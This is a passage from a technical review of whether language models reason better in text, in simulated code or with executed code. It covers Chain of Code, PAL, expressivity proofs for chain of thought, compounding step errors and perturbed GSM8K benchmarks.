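Chain of Code is a method for problems that are only partly computable. To count the fruit in a list, the model might write a loop that calls `is_fruit(object)`, a function that doesn't exist. Python runs the lines it can, and the model supplies the results of the rest. Li and colleagues also tested versions in which the model simulated the whole program, to find out what each part of the method contributed.

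On GSM8K, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 16% when it answered immediately. It scored 22% when it wrote a program and then guessed the output, and 45% when it wrote down the value of every program variable after each line. It scored 63% with ordinary text reasoning and 71% when Python ran the program.

Tracking the state doubled simulation's score but still left it 18 points behind text, perhaps because a state trace records less than a text solution does. In one example, Roger has five balls and buys two packs of three. The text solution shows that two packs make 6, then adds 5 to get 11. The state trace goes straight from 5 to 11 because the program does the multiplication and the addition on one line.

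This table sets the experiments side by side. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of 23 tasks that language models found difficult.

| Experiment | Working between program and answer | Text | Simulated | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, Codex, GSM8K | None | 65.6 | 23.2 | 72.0 |
| Li and colleagues, text-davinci-003, GSM8K | None | 63 | 22 | 71 |
| Li and colleagues, text-davinci-003, GSM8K | Values of variables after each line | 63 | 45 | 71 |
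| Li and colleagues, GPT-4, BIG-Bench Hard | No fixed format | 78 | 75 | 82 |
| Tong and colleagues, six models, 40 tasks | Written reasoning about the program | 17.2 | 17.4 | 48.8 |

The gap between text and simulation closes as the model gets more room to work. With the same loose instructions as GPT-4, the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo scored 45% by simulating and 56% in text. Models also improved over these years, which could explain part of the change, and the tasks differ. But a better model can't explain the rise from 22% to 45% in simulation, because both scores come from GPT-3.5-turbo.

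The effect is clearest on a BIG-Bench Hard puzzle in which the model has to follow who holds which object while people swap them. Text-davinci-003 got 24% right, about chance, when it guessed the program's output, and 71% when it tracked the program's state. Accuracy was 72% with text reasoning and 96% when Python ran the program.

Longer computations take more written steps and are harder for models to simulate. In *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models*, La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2024) tested models on sorting algorithms and nested loops. They found that a routine's computational complexity (how fast the number of steps grows with the input) directly affects how well a model can simulate it. They also proposed a prompt that tells the model to follow the program line by line. A short program can take thousands of steps to run, so most of the computation can remain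 after a model has written correct code.

### Objections to the three-route result

The low scores are the most obvious weakness of the three-route experiment. If the models fail at nearly everything when they execute the steps themselves, text and simulation could look equal because both score close to zero. Tong and colleagues break the scores down by how the number of steps grows with input size.

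| Type of task | Problems | Text | Simulated | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic arithmetic | 180 | 46.2 | 47.3 | 86.2 |
| Binary search | 35 | 22.4 | 28.6 | 32.9 |
| Selection and string matching (steps grow with input size) | 135 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Tasks whose steps grow with the square of input size | 297 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 38.9 |
| NP-hard optimization (no known method is fast on all large inputs) | 360 | 17.6 | 16.8 | 69.7 |
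| Ten other tasks, including sorting and scheduling | 106 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The ten tasks in the last row are not useful for comparing text and code. Writing a program that sorts a list is easy, so a score of zero with a Python interpreter probably means the answers weren't in the format the scoring expected. Leaving these tasks out raises the three overall scores to about 19.0%, 19.2% and 54.0% and changes nothing else.

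Low scores also shrink any effect the experiment might detect. The models executed about a third of their correct programs correctly, so an improvement in formulation would raise the final score by only about a third as much. The upper end of the confidence interval for simulation's lead over text is 0.61 points, which would correspond to an improvement in formulation of about 2 points. The experiment could still miss a large benefit if code helped mainly with problems that are too long for the models to execute.

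Text and simulation were also about equal on basic arithmetic, where scores are far above the floor. But these problems need hardly any formulation, since the question already specifies what to calculate. The tasks that are hard to formulate mostly have low scores.

More than half of the benefit of running code comes from the six NP-hard tasks. For these tasks, Python had access to PuLP, a library that solves many optimization problems in a single call. If a program uses PuLP, a model working through the program without running it has no steps to follow and has to find the best solution itself. Davis raised the same problem about SymPy.

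Another objection is that the models may have ignored their own programs. In the simulation condition, a model gave its program, reasoning and answer in one response. It could have written a function, reasoned about the question much as it would have without one, and given the same answer. If this happened often, it would be an uninteresting explanation for the close match between text and simulation.

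The evidence on stronger models is thin. Tong and colleagues ran small tests on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, and on models that specialize in code, such as Grok Code Fast 1 and Qwen3-Coder. Each method's score covers only the responses their software could read. The next table shows the percentage right among scored responses and, after the slash, the percentage right out of all 350 responses, counting unscored ones as wrong.

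| Model | Text | Simulated | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6 / 42.6 | 41.4 / 41.4 | 54.0 / 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.7 / 49.7 | 73.4 / 33.1 | 77.5 / 30.6 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 47.7 / 47.7 | 47.7 / 47.7 | 56.0 / 45.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 30.2 / 29.7 | 26.9 / 26.9 | 56.2 / 48.0 |

GPT-5.4 shows the same main pattern, but running the code gains it much less, between 9 and 13 points. The Opus results are inconclusive because simulation beats text by 21 points or loses by 17, depending on how missing responses are counted. With Grok, running the code may not help at all. So the finding that text and simulation perform about equally has some support beyond the original six models, but the 31-point gain from running code probably doesn't carry over to stronger models.

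All 40 tasks are algorithmic, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that results may differ on open-ended or ambiguous problems. The tasks specify the computation fairly directly, whereas in a word problem the model has to work out the computation from a story.

### Formulation and arithmetic in word problems

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, measured formulation in word problems without using programs. In one of their examples, Weng earns 12 dollars an hour and works for 50 minutes. They turn a question like this into four tests:

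- Give the answer, which is 10.
- Work out the value of 12 × (50/60).
- Write the expression that solves the problem, without calculating it.
- Write the expression for a version in which Weng earns *x* dollars an hour and works for *y* minutes, which is *x* × (*y*/60).

Cheng and colleagues tested formulation and execution separately, asking models either to write an expression or to calculate a given one. The models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and had 1 to 32 billion parameters. When they had to respond immediately, they were much better at writing expressions than at calculating them.

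Then the models wrote out their steps first. Averaged over four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, accuracy rose by these amounts.

| What the model had to produce | Gain from writing steps (points) |
|---|---|
| The answer to the word problem | 62.8 |
| The value of a given expression | 58.7 |
| An expression with numbers | 17.6 |
| An expression with letters | 6.7 |

Text reasoning improved the scores of Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters by just over one point on expressions with letters. So it mostly helps these models with the arithmetic, and they can often formulate the problem without it. This fits the PAL test, in which writing a program and then answering without any written steps was hardly better than answering immediately.

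Cheng and colleagues also examined the internal states of the Llama model with 8 billion parameters. A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, and copying one layer's internal state from one problem into another shows what that layer contributes. On simple one-step problems, the model determined the operation, such as addition, around layers 13 and 14, brought in the numbers around layers 15 and 16, and calculated the result from about layer 18. Copying the state for "*x* − *y*" into a problem about 5 + 3 changed the answer from 8 to 2. Formulation and execution are thus partly separate even when the model writes out no intermediate steps, at least on simple problems.

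Breaking a problem into steps does help a model formulate it, in code as well as in text, which qualifies the finding that written steps do little for formulation. In another PAL test, Gao and colleagues had Codex write each solution as a single expression, such as `return 5 + 2 + 2`, and let Python calculate it. The score on GSM8K fell from 72.0% to 47.8%. Python did the arithmetic both times, so the whole loss came from formulation. This 24.2-point effect is larger than the 17.6 points that Cheng and colleagues found for expressions with numbers, but it is in the same direction.

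The small gain on expressions with letters is also uncertain. GPT-4o mini graded those expressions and agreed with human graders on 94% of a sample of 120. That 6% error rate is about as large as the average gain, although the errors need not favor either side.

### When code helps without an interpreter

Some evidence suggests that the form of code can help a model even when no computer runs it. The variable-name tests by Gao and colleagues bear on this only indirectly, because Python still ran the programs, but for the same reason they cleanly measure how well the model formulated the problems. Programs with single-letter names scored 59.0%, below text reasoning, and adding English comments raised the score to 69.0%. The structure of code without any English was therefore a worse way to formulate the problems than text, which scored higher despite arithmetic errors.

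*Code Prompting Elicits Conditional Reasoning Abilities in Text+Code LLMs* (Puerto, Tutek and colleagues, 2024) tests this more directly. Its questions depend on rules, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit or what follows from the rules of an invented board game. The model first rewrites the question and the rules as code, with a variable for each key fact, an `if` statement for each condition and the original text as comments. The code is never run; the model reads it, reasons in ordinary language and answers.

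Puerto and colleagues compared this with the plain question on GPT-3.5 and two Mistral models, using F1, a score that penalizes both missed and false answers. Code scored higher in 11 of 15 comparisons. The largest gain was on the board-game questions that need three steps of reasoning, where GPT-3.5's score rose from 27.8 to 50.3. On ShARC, a set of questions about rules from conversations, the same model's score fell from 63.0 to 55.0.

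To check whether the syntax of code was responsible, they translated the code back into prose that kept its variables and conditions. Accuracy fell on every dataset, and they concluded that code syntax itself helps. But in their GPT-3.5 results on the development questions, the drop was usually much smaller than code's original lead.

| Questions | Code's lead over the plain question | Loss when the code became prose |
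|---|---|---|
| ConditionalQA (benefits and other rules) | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| Board games, one step | 15.4 | 1.4 |
| Board games, two steps | 22.1 | 5.4 |
| Board games, three steps | 16.1 | 3.7 |

On the board-game questions, between three-quarters and nine-tenths of the gain remained in prose. Most of it therefore came from restating the problem as a list of facts and conditions, which a model can do in any language. The scores are noisy, with plain-question results on the harder board games differing by more than 10 points between two runs. Adding examples to the prompt also narrowed the gap between code and text.

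Puerto and colleagues suggest that code makes it easier to keep track of facts. They stopped GPT-3.5 after each sentence of its reasoning and asked about every key fact. On the three-step board-game questions that it went on to answer correctly, it got 54% of these checks wrong with text prompts and 14% with code prompts. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the text checks asked whether a statement was true and the code checks asked for the value of a variable. On ConditionalQA, the model with text prompts failed 71% of the checks on questions it answered correctly and 61% on those it got wrong, so it can't have needed what the checks measured.

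Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) report a stronger result in *Language Models as Compilers*. Their method, Think-and-Execute, has a model work out the logic shared by all the questions in a task and write it as pseudocode, an outline that looks like a program but needn't run. The model then adapts the outline to each question and simulates running it. This beat both text reasoning and Program of Thoughts, which runs its code, on a range of algorithmic tasks. Pseudocode also worked better than plain-language guidance.

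The two experiments differ in what the model simulates, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the equal scores that Tong and colleagues found. Tong and colleagues had the model write a new program for every problem, whereas Think-and-Execute uses one plan for the whole task, so the model doesn't have to find the right logic again each time. The plan also contains print statements, which lead the model to write out intermediate results. Both features could help without any special benefit from code, although the comparison with plain-language guidance suggests that the code-like form adds something.

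The results from Li and colleagues are just as mixed on individual tasks. Across BIG-Bench Hard, simulation with a state trace averaged 63% and text 72%, but simulation scored higher on seven of the 23 tasks. Its largest gain over text was on questions about when a person could have gone somewhere, given their schedule. Text-davinci-003 got 60% of these right in text and 93% by simulating a program. On multi-step arithmetic expressions, it got 48% right in text and none by simulation, while Python got all of them right.

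## What theory says text can and cannot compute

Experiments measure particular models, and later models may do better, but a proof can cover every model of a given kind. Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers and then output one token. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer that writes enough intermediate steps can solve any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of computing steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Such problems include sorting a list, finding a shortest route and solving a system of linear equations.

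A model reasoning in text can in principle compute almost anything that a practical program can, but it makes mistakes in long calculations and has limited room to write them out.

### Why written steps add power

A transformer that answers immediately can do only a fixed number of operations in sequence, however long the question is. Each token it writes goes back in as input and gives it another pass through the layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains that writing T steps raises the number of operations it can do in sequence to T.

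Merrill and Sabharwal's proof has a transformer simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording the machine's new internal state, the symbols it wrote and the directions it moved. To work out the next step, the transformer needs the symbol the machine is now reading. It finds this symbol using its earlier tokens, which serve as memory as well as working. It adds up the recorded moves to get the machine's position, then looks up what the machine wrote on its last visit there.

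Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate the transformer, using roughly t² operations to produce t tokens because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. A transformer that writes a polynomial number of tokens can therefore solve exactly the polynomial-time problems, and with shorter working it can solve less.

| Working written for a question of n tokens | What the transformer can compute |
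|---|---|
| None | Only what circuits of a fixed depth can compute in parallel |
| About log n tokens | At most the problems that need very little memory |
| About n tokens | At least anything a Turing machine can do in about n steps |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Every polynomial-time problem, and nothing more |

These results are about idealized transformers. A transformer uses attention to draw on earlier tokens, and in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, attention gives equal weight to a few chosen tokens and none to the others. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, instead used softmax, the smoother weighting in real models, but their construction needs exponentially more tokens than the machine it simulates takes steps. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*,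 avoided this exponential increase by letting the transformer grow slightly with the length of the computation. They also accounted for rounding and calculated that the 16-bit numbers common in real models would be precise enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

A proof that suitable parameters exist doesn't show that training will find them. Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by writing out a systematic trial-and-error search. Models that regularly replaced their written steps with a short summary reliably solved very hard puzzles. Models of the same size that kept all their steps failed once the text grew past a certain length.

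The proofs show that every practical computation can be expressed in text. The simulated machine can be one that runs any program it is given, so a single transformer could in principle simulate every program that finishes within a chosen polynomial time. But this assumes that someone has already supplied the program. The theorem doesn't cover whether a model that reads a word problem comes up with the right plan, so it leaves open whether models formulate problems better in code.

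### Errors over many steps

The formula for carry errors in long addition applies to any solution in which errors are independent and a single mistake makes the answer wrong. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves that N steps that each fail with probability ε all succeed with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. For 1,000 steps, that probability is about 37% at 99.9% accuracy per step and about 90% at 99.99%.

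Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how long a task can be before the chance of success drops to a chosen level s. With accuracy p per step, that length is ln(s) / ln(p). For a 50% chance of success, the limit is 693 steps at 99.9% accuracy and 6,931 at 99.99%, so cutting the error rate tenfold allows tasks ten times as long. A loop of ten million steps would need an error rate of about one in 14 million for the same chance of success.

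In practice the error rate doesn't stay constant. To measure execution alone, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then a series of those words whose numbers the model had to add to a running total. The instructions contained the whole plan, so the models only had to carry it out. When models had to give each new total without working, nearly all got the first one right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, and planting errors in earlier turns led to more mistakes later.

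Earlier mistakes did not throw off reasoning models, which completed many more steps. Given many words at once, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it did not write out its reasoning, while its reasoning version, R1, managed more than 100. Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. If GPT-5's errors were independent and it had a 50% chance of completing 2,100 steps correctly, it made about one uncorrected error every 3,000 steps.

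Models may also make more errors per step simply because the working gets longer. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested models on puzzles that involve moving items into a target order. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed ten moves and 34% of those that needed 30. A constant error rate that gives 78% at ten moves would give 47% at 30. Guo and colleagues instead modelled an error rate that rises by about 0.1 percentage points with each move. From the same starting point, that gives 35% at 30 moves. They estimated the rise from results of this kind, so the close match is not independent evidence. Deeper puzzles are also harder to plan, so some of the fall probably comes from formulation. Each model's accuracy dropped below 50% at between 19 and 31 moves. Most grade-school word problems take far fewer steps.

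Models can make many errors and still finish a long computation correctly if something catches the errors along the way. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call gave the model the strategy and the current position, and the model returned one move and the new position. For each move, ordinary software discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted and kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. The system made every move correctly.

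Meyerson and colleagues' formula shows why a small lead in votes is enough. Suppose each reply is right with probability p and, in the worst case, all wrong replies agree with each other. If an answer needs a lead of k votes to win, the right answer wins with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). At 99.9% accuracy and a lead of three, a vote goes wrong about once in a billion times, so a million votes all go right about 99.9% of the time. Without voting, the chance of a perfect run would be practically zero. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The formula assumes independent errors, but the actual errors were not perfectly independent, since one move took 18 rounds of voting to settle.

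Unreliable execution, one explanation for code's lead, doesn't put a fixed limit on text, because extra writing can make execution more reliable. But the system needed more than three million replies to do what a short program does almost instantly, and the software around the model did some of the work by counting votes and passing on each position.

### Room to write the steps

How many whole numbers from 1 to 10,000,000 are divisible by 3 or 5? A program can check them all:

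```
count = 0
for n in range(1, 10000001):
    if n % 3 == 0 or n % 5 == 0:
        count += 1
print(count)
```

A program that checks 10 million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write. Checking them in words, at ten tokens each, would take 100 million. For comparison, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of this field, gives 256,000 tokens as an example of how much text a real model can take in at once.

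Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, turned this difference into a theorem, using four definitions.

- Support: all the outputs that a model has some chance of producing for a given question.
- Token cost: the total length of the question, everything the model writes, and everything that goes to and from the tool. The cost must stay within the token budget B.
- Strategy: a set of solutions that solve the problem with the same core algorithm, whether in words or in code.
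- Feasible support under budget B: all the strategies for which the model has some chance of producing at least one version that costs no more than B.

According to the theorem, for any non-trivial kind of algorithmic problem and any budget B, there is a problem size n_B at which a text-only model's feasible support is a strict subset of a tool-using model's. That is, every strategy that fits the budget in text also fits with a tool, and at least one fits only with a tool. The first part holds because a tool-using model can always choose not to use the tool. For the second, Lin and Xu argue that writing out an algorithm's steps uses more of the budget as the problem grows, while the program uses the same amount, so a large enough problem exceeds the budget only in text.

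The theorem as worded is false because it fixes the problem size before the budget. If the question goes up to 1,000 instead of ten million, checking every number in words takes about 10,000 tokens, so any budget comfortably above that is enough. The proof instead supports the claim that, for each budget large enough to hold the question and the program, there is a problem size beyond which the strategy fits only as a program. If the budget is B tokens and text needs at least c tokens per step, that size is B/c. With a budget of 256,000 tokens and ten tokens per step, it is 25,600.

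The question also has to be short compared with the computation. One of Lin and Xu's examples is a system of 1,000 linear equations, which a program solves with a single library call. But the system has a million coefficients, and if they are in the question, they count towards the budget whichever method the model uses. A system of 100 equations is a better example. Its 10,000 coefficients fit into 256,000 tokens, but solving it by elimination takes about 333,000 multiplications and as many subtractions, which are too many to fit.

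When the computation is about as long as the question, code saves much less. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves this kind of bound for parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The written steps must grow in proportion to the string, at least in an idealized transformer whose attention heads each look at one token at a time. If they were much shorter, some of the digits could be fixed so that the rest had no effect on anything the model wrote, including its answer. But changing any of the remaining digits changes the parity, so the answer would sometimes be wrong. In tests on strings of up to 500 digits, small transformers succeeded when they wrote down only every third intermediate result, but not when they skipped many more. Since the string itself counts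 toward the total length, writing out the steps increases that total only by a roughly constant factor.

A more basic limitation is that the theorem compares strategies, and a problem can have more than one. Running the loop in text is infeasible, but a model can answer the divisibility question in one line of text. There are 3,333,333 multiples of 3, 2,000,000 multiples of 5, and 666,666 multiples of both, so the answer is 4,666,667. The definition of a strategy is also loose, because it isn't clear whether a text-only model that writes the program and then guesses its output would count as using the same algorithm.

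Some problems, however, have no shortcut, and Merrill and Sabharwal's bound supplies the argument for this that Lin and Xu's proof lacks. A Turing machine can reproduce a model's t tokens of working in roughly t² operations, so a problem that needs many more operations than that can't be solved in t tokens of text, whatever the strategy. Complexity theorists have long known that, for any fixed power of the input's length, some polynomial-time problems take more time than that. So for any chosen power of the question's length, there are problems that a fixed program can solve but that need longer working than that in text.

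Lin and Xu's budget limits how much text the model can hold at once. Brösamle and Eckstein proved that a transformer that summarizes its working and continues from the summary needs room only for what the computation has to remember. Checking the ten million numbers requires remembering only the current number and the count, so it would fit easily. But the total text the model writes still grows with the number of steps. At 100 tokens a second, writing 100 million tokens would take more than 11 days.

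With these corrections, the theorem supports the explanation that a model could execute the steps correctly in text but would exceed its token budget. This explanation applies to problems with short questions, long computations and no shortcut. Such problems are rare in school mathematics and more common in competitions such as AIME.

### Outputs that text cannot guess

Lin and Xu's other theorem is meant to hold without any limit on length. It concerns the claim that reinforcement learning can't discover a solution that the model has no chance of producing. Lin and Xu wanted to prove that a tool removes this restriction.

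Real language models give every token at least a tiny probability, so their support, the set of outputs with nonzero probability, includes every possible text. Lin and Xu therefore use empirical support, which includes only outputs whose probability is at least some threshold ε. Their theorem is that, for some ε and some family of problems, a text-only model's empirical support is a strict subset of a tool-using model's.

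The proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary black box that answers each new input with a random string of m bits and repeats that answer if given the same input again. Suppose a solution requires the oracle's answer to some input. A model that can call the oracle gets the string for certain, while a text-only model has to guess it and succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ. If the models are otherwise the same, the text-only model's probability of producing the full solution is 2⁻ᵐ times the other's. For 256 bits, that factor is about 10⁻⁷⁷, which makes it easy to choose a threshold between the two probabilities.

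The other half of the proof, that the tool-using model can produce everything the text-only model can, needs a small fix. Lin and Xu argue that the tool-using model could give each text solution some probability, but that probability might be below the threshold. If both use the same underlying model, as the rest of the proof assumes, they give the same probability to any solution that never calls the tool, so the argument works for those solutions.

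However, a random oracle is very different from a Python interpreter. Its answers are random, so no amount of reasoning can reproduce them. The theorem therefore shows that a tool can supply information the model doesn't have, as web search does, whereas an interpreter only carries out instructions the model has written.

Lin and Xu describe the oracle as an idealization of real hash functions such as SHA-256, which turns any message into 256 bits that look random. But SHA-256 is a published procedure that a person could compute by hand. Hashing a short message takes roughly 2,000 additions, rotations and similar operations on 32-bit numbers. A model that did each operation correctly 99.9% of the time would get the right hash about 14% of the time, or about 82% of the time at 99.99% accuracy. The 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of success therefore applies to a model that doesn't try to calculate the hash.

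This is hard to see in the proof because it counts exact strings of text. It uses the probability that the text-only model writes a tool call followed immediately by the right result, and leaves out solutions in which the model works out the hash in between. Lin and Xu acknowledge that a model might simulate the computation in words, which is why they also consider token budgets. The oracle theorem therefore gives no reason to think that text lacks a capability that running code provides. Their experiments, in which a model trained to use an interpreter solved competition problems that a text-only model missed, are evidence that doesn't depend on either theorem.

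### A model in which code is never worse

Tong and colleagues' theorem is about how useful a written solution is to whoever reads it, not about running it on a computer. They describe each solution with two sets of numbers. The core, *b*, represents everything that determines the answer, such as the operations and their order. The surface, *u*, represents details that don't affect the answer, such as variable names in code or phrasing in prose.

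The correct answer is a weighted sum of the core plus random noise. The reader predicts it with a weighted sum of the core and the surface, *a* × *b* + *v* × *u*. An ideal reader would set *v* to zero and ignore the surface, but a real one might be influenced by it. Tong and colleagues' central assumption is that text and code have the same core, and that the surface of text is the surface of code plus extra variation that averages to zero and carries no information about the answer.

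From there the theorem takes a few lines. With a single number for each part, a reader's average squared error on code is

(error from the core) + *v*² × (variance of code's surface)

and on text it is

(error from the core) + *v*² × (variance of code's surface + variance of the extra part)

The core errors are identical, so the error on text is larger by *v*² times the extra variance, which can't be negative. For example, if code's surface has a variance of 1, the extra part has a variance of 2 and *v* is 0.5, the surface adds 0.25 to the error on code and 0.75 to the error on text. The full theorem replaces variances with covariance matrices, which describe how several numbers vary together, but the argument is the same. No reader of this kind does worse on code than on text, and the ideal reader does equally well on both.

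The proof assumes its conclusion, since text can't be better than code if it is code plus irrelevant variation. Someone could just as well assume that code is text plus irrelevant variation, because programs contain import statements, declarations and punctuation that have nothing to do with the problem. The same proof would then show that text is never worse than code.

Tong and colleagues list three ways the assumption could fail. Code might leave out information that matters, text might contain useful information of its own, or the reader might use something outside the core. The first two are quite plausible. Programs leave out the intermediate results that text reasoning contains, which may be why translated programs helped Claude Haiku 4.5 less than ordinary text reasoning did. A perfect reader could work out those results from the instructions, but a language model that sometimes multiplies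 wrongly can use them. English can also carry useful information, as PAL's variable names did.

More varied solutions may help when a language model makes many attempts at one problem, which would fit text's lead on pass@100 in the experiments by Jie and colleagues. In the linear model, variation can only add error, because the reader gets one solution and makes one prediction.

The theorem also can't show whether a model formulates problems better in code, because it assumes that both solutions have the same core. If a model sets up the equations for Gretchen's coins correctly in code but misreads the question in prose, the cores differ and the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem also doesn't cover execution errors or token budgets, because the reader's prediction takes a single step of arithmetic no matter how long a computation the solution describes.

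## Changing the numbers, names and wording of problems

Changing a problem and asking it again is another way to distinguish formulation from execution. Giving Olivia 4718203 dollars instead of 23 makes execution harder without changing the plan. If the question adds that two of the five bagels have sesame seeds, the calculation stays the same, but the model has to recognize that the 2 is irrelevant, which is part of formulation.

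An interpreter should help more as the numbers in a problem get larger. If writing code also helps a model formulate problems, code should lose less accuracy than text when the wording changes or the question contains irrelevant facts.

### Larger numbers

Gao and colleagues built a test set called GSM-Hard by replacing one number in each GSM8K test question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Codex's accuracy fell from 65.6% to 23.1% when it reasoned in text and from 72.0% to 61.2% when it wrote programs, so code's lead grew from 6 points to 38.

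Gao and colleagues checked whether the large numbers confused the model's reasoning as well as its arithmetic by comparing Codex's text solutions to 25 questions before and after the change. In 16 cases the reasoning was nearly identical, which suggests that the errors came from arithmetic. In one question about a bumper car rink, the number of red cars rose from 12 to 9,318,738 while the total stayed at 75. Codex followed the same steps both times, but with the large number it calculated −55,828,829 yellow cars instead of −46,593,607. Adding worked examples with large numbers to the prompt raised the score only from 23.3% to 23.8%.

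This check is less clear-cut than it sounds, because a large number can also change the plan. Gao and colleagues count two solutions to a problem about contact lenses at 10% off as identical, but only the one with the large number applies the discount. Another problem takes 2 dollars off each of three baskets of food. Codex subtracted 3 × 2 when the numbers were small and 18 × 2 when one was large.

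The lower score for programs suggests the same, since Python handles seven digits as easily as two. But some of the drop may come from errors in GSM-Hard itself.

### Faulty questions in GSM-Hard

Most of GSM-Hard's reference answers came from PAL. When a program had solved the original question, Gao and colleagues put the new number into it and ran it again. They sampled more programs for the questions PAL had missed and worked out the last 50 answers by hand. Programs therefore supplied about 96% of the answers. If Codex wrote the same program for the altered question, with only the number changed, its answer would match the reference. The 10.8-point fall therefore means that Codex often wrote a different program, or that the substitution sometimes went wrong.

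*MARIO* (Liao, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes at least one case where this went wrong. In the altered problem, three friends have caught 780,786 Pokémon in total, instead of the original 339, and the question is how many one of them caught. The reference answer is still 147, the answer to the original question, because the program had 339 written into its last line. The correct algebra gives 347,012⅓, which isn't a whole number of Pokémon.

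Other questions became impossible. In one, Farmer Brown has 3,016,226 chickens and cows with 70 legs in total, and the reference answer is 6,032,417 chickens, which requires −3,016,191 cows. Liao and colleagues' model, which mixes text with code, detected that one of the animal counts was negative and gave no answer, so the scoring counted it as wrong. That model scored 50.0% on GSM-Hard. ToRA-Code, which relies more on code, scored 56.0%, though it had led by only 2.5 points on GSM8K.

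Liao and colleagues advise against using GSM-Hard until someone fixes it. They don't count the faulty questions, and their claim that the solutions still use the old numbers is too broad, since two of their three examples use the new ones. Faulty questions penalize a model that checks whether its answer makes sense. But Codex gave −55,828,829 yellow cars as an answer without questioning it, so refusals probably explain little of its 42.5-point fall in accuracy when reasoning in text.

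### Counting both kinds of error

A later experiment avoids impossible questions and measures formulation and execution separately. In *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025) took 100 GSM8K questions that involve no division and generated 5,000 variants at each of six number sizes, without letting any result go negative. The models solved them in text. Whenever an answer was wrong, GPT-4o translated the model's written steps into Python, mistakes included, and an interpreter ran the code. If the code gave the right answer, the model had made an execution error, either in its arithmetic or in copying a number. Otherwise it had formulated the problem wrongly. Shrestha and colleagues checked 200 responses by hand and found that 197 were classified correctly.

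The table shows the percentage of questions with each kind of error. "Small" numbers have as many digits as those in the original questions, and "large" numbers run from one million to ten million.

| Model | Formulation errors, small | Formulation errors, large | Execution errors, small | Execution errors, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.3 | 38.5 | 3.6 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.5 | 19.4 | 1.9 | 68.8 |
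| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.5 | 17.3 | 0.5 | 38.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0 | 9.9 | 0.4 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 5.1 | 5.3 | 0.1 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Larger numbers mostly cause execution errors, as the results on GSM-Hard suggested. In the weaker models they also cause formulation errors, even though the questions require the same reasoning. Shrestha and colleagues suspect that models rarely see such numbers in training. The models can still find a correct plan, though. When four of them made 48 attempts at each question, the share of questions with at least one correct plan differed by no more than 2 points between small and large numbers.

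The execution columns also show how many text solutions an interpreter could correct. With small numbers, it would correct 0.5% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers and 0.1% of GPT-4o's, which helps explain why programs lost their lead on GSM8K as models improved. With large numbers, it would correct 38.6% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers and 5.2% of GPT-4o's.

The reasoning model o3-mini handled the larger numbers without an interpreter, but its responses grew from an average of 253 tokens on the original questions to 580 with the largest numbers. It made 4 to 6 formulation errors per 100 questions at every number size, but this rate is hard to interpret because some GSM8K questions are faulty. *KisMATH* (2025) reports that 11 of 1,000 randomly chosen test questions had a wrong reference answer and another 9 were ambiguous.

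### Irrelevant facts and new wording

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. They kept the numbers close to the original range so that the arithmetic would stay easy. The accuracy of text reasoning was fairly stable when only the names changed but fell when the numbers changed. GPT-4o's score hardly fell. Some models may have done better on the original questions because they had seen them in training.

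Adding irrelevant facts to the problems lowered accuracy much more. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185 instead of 190. Accuracy on such questions fell for every model Mirzadeh and colleagues tested, by more than 65% in the worst case. They tested only text, but an interpreter couldn't have caught this error, because a program with `sunday = 2 * friday - 5` runs and prints 185.

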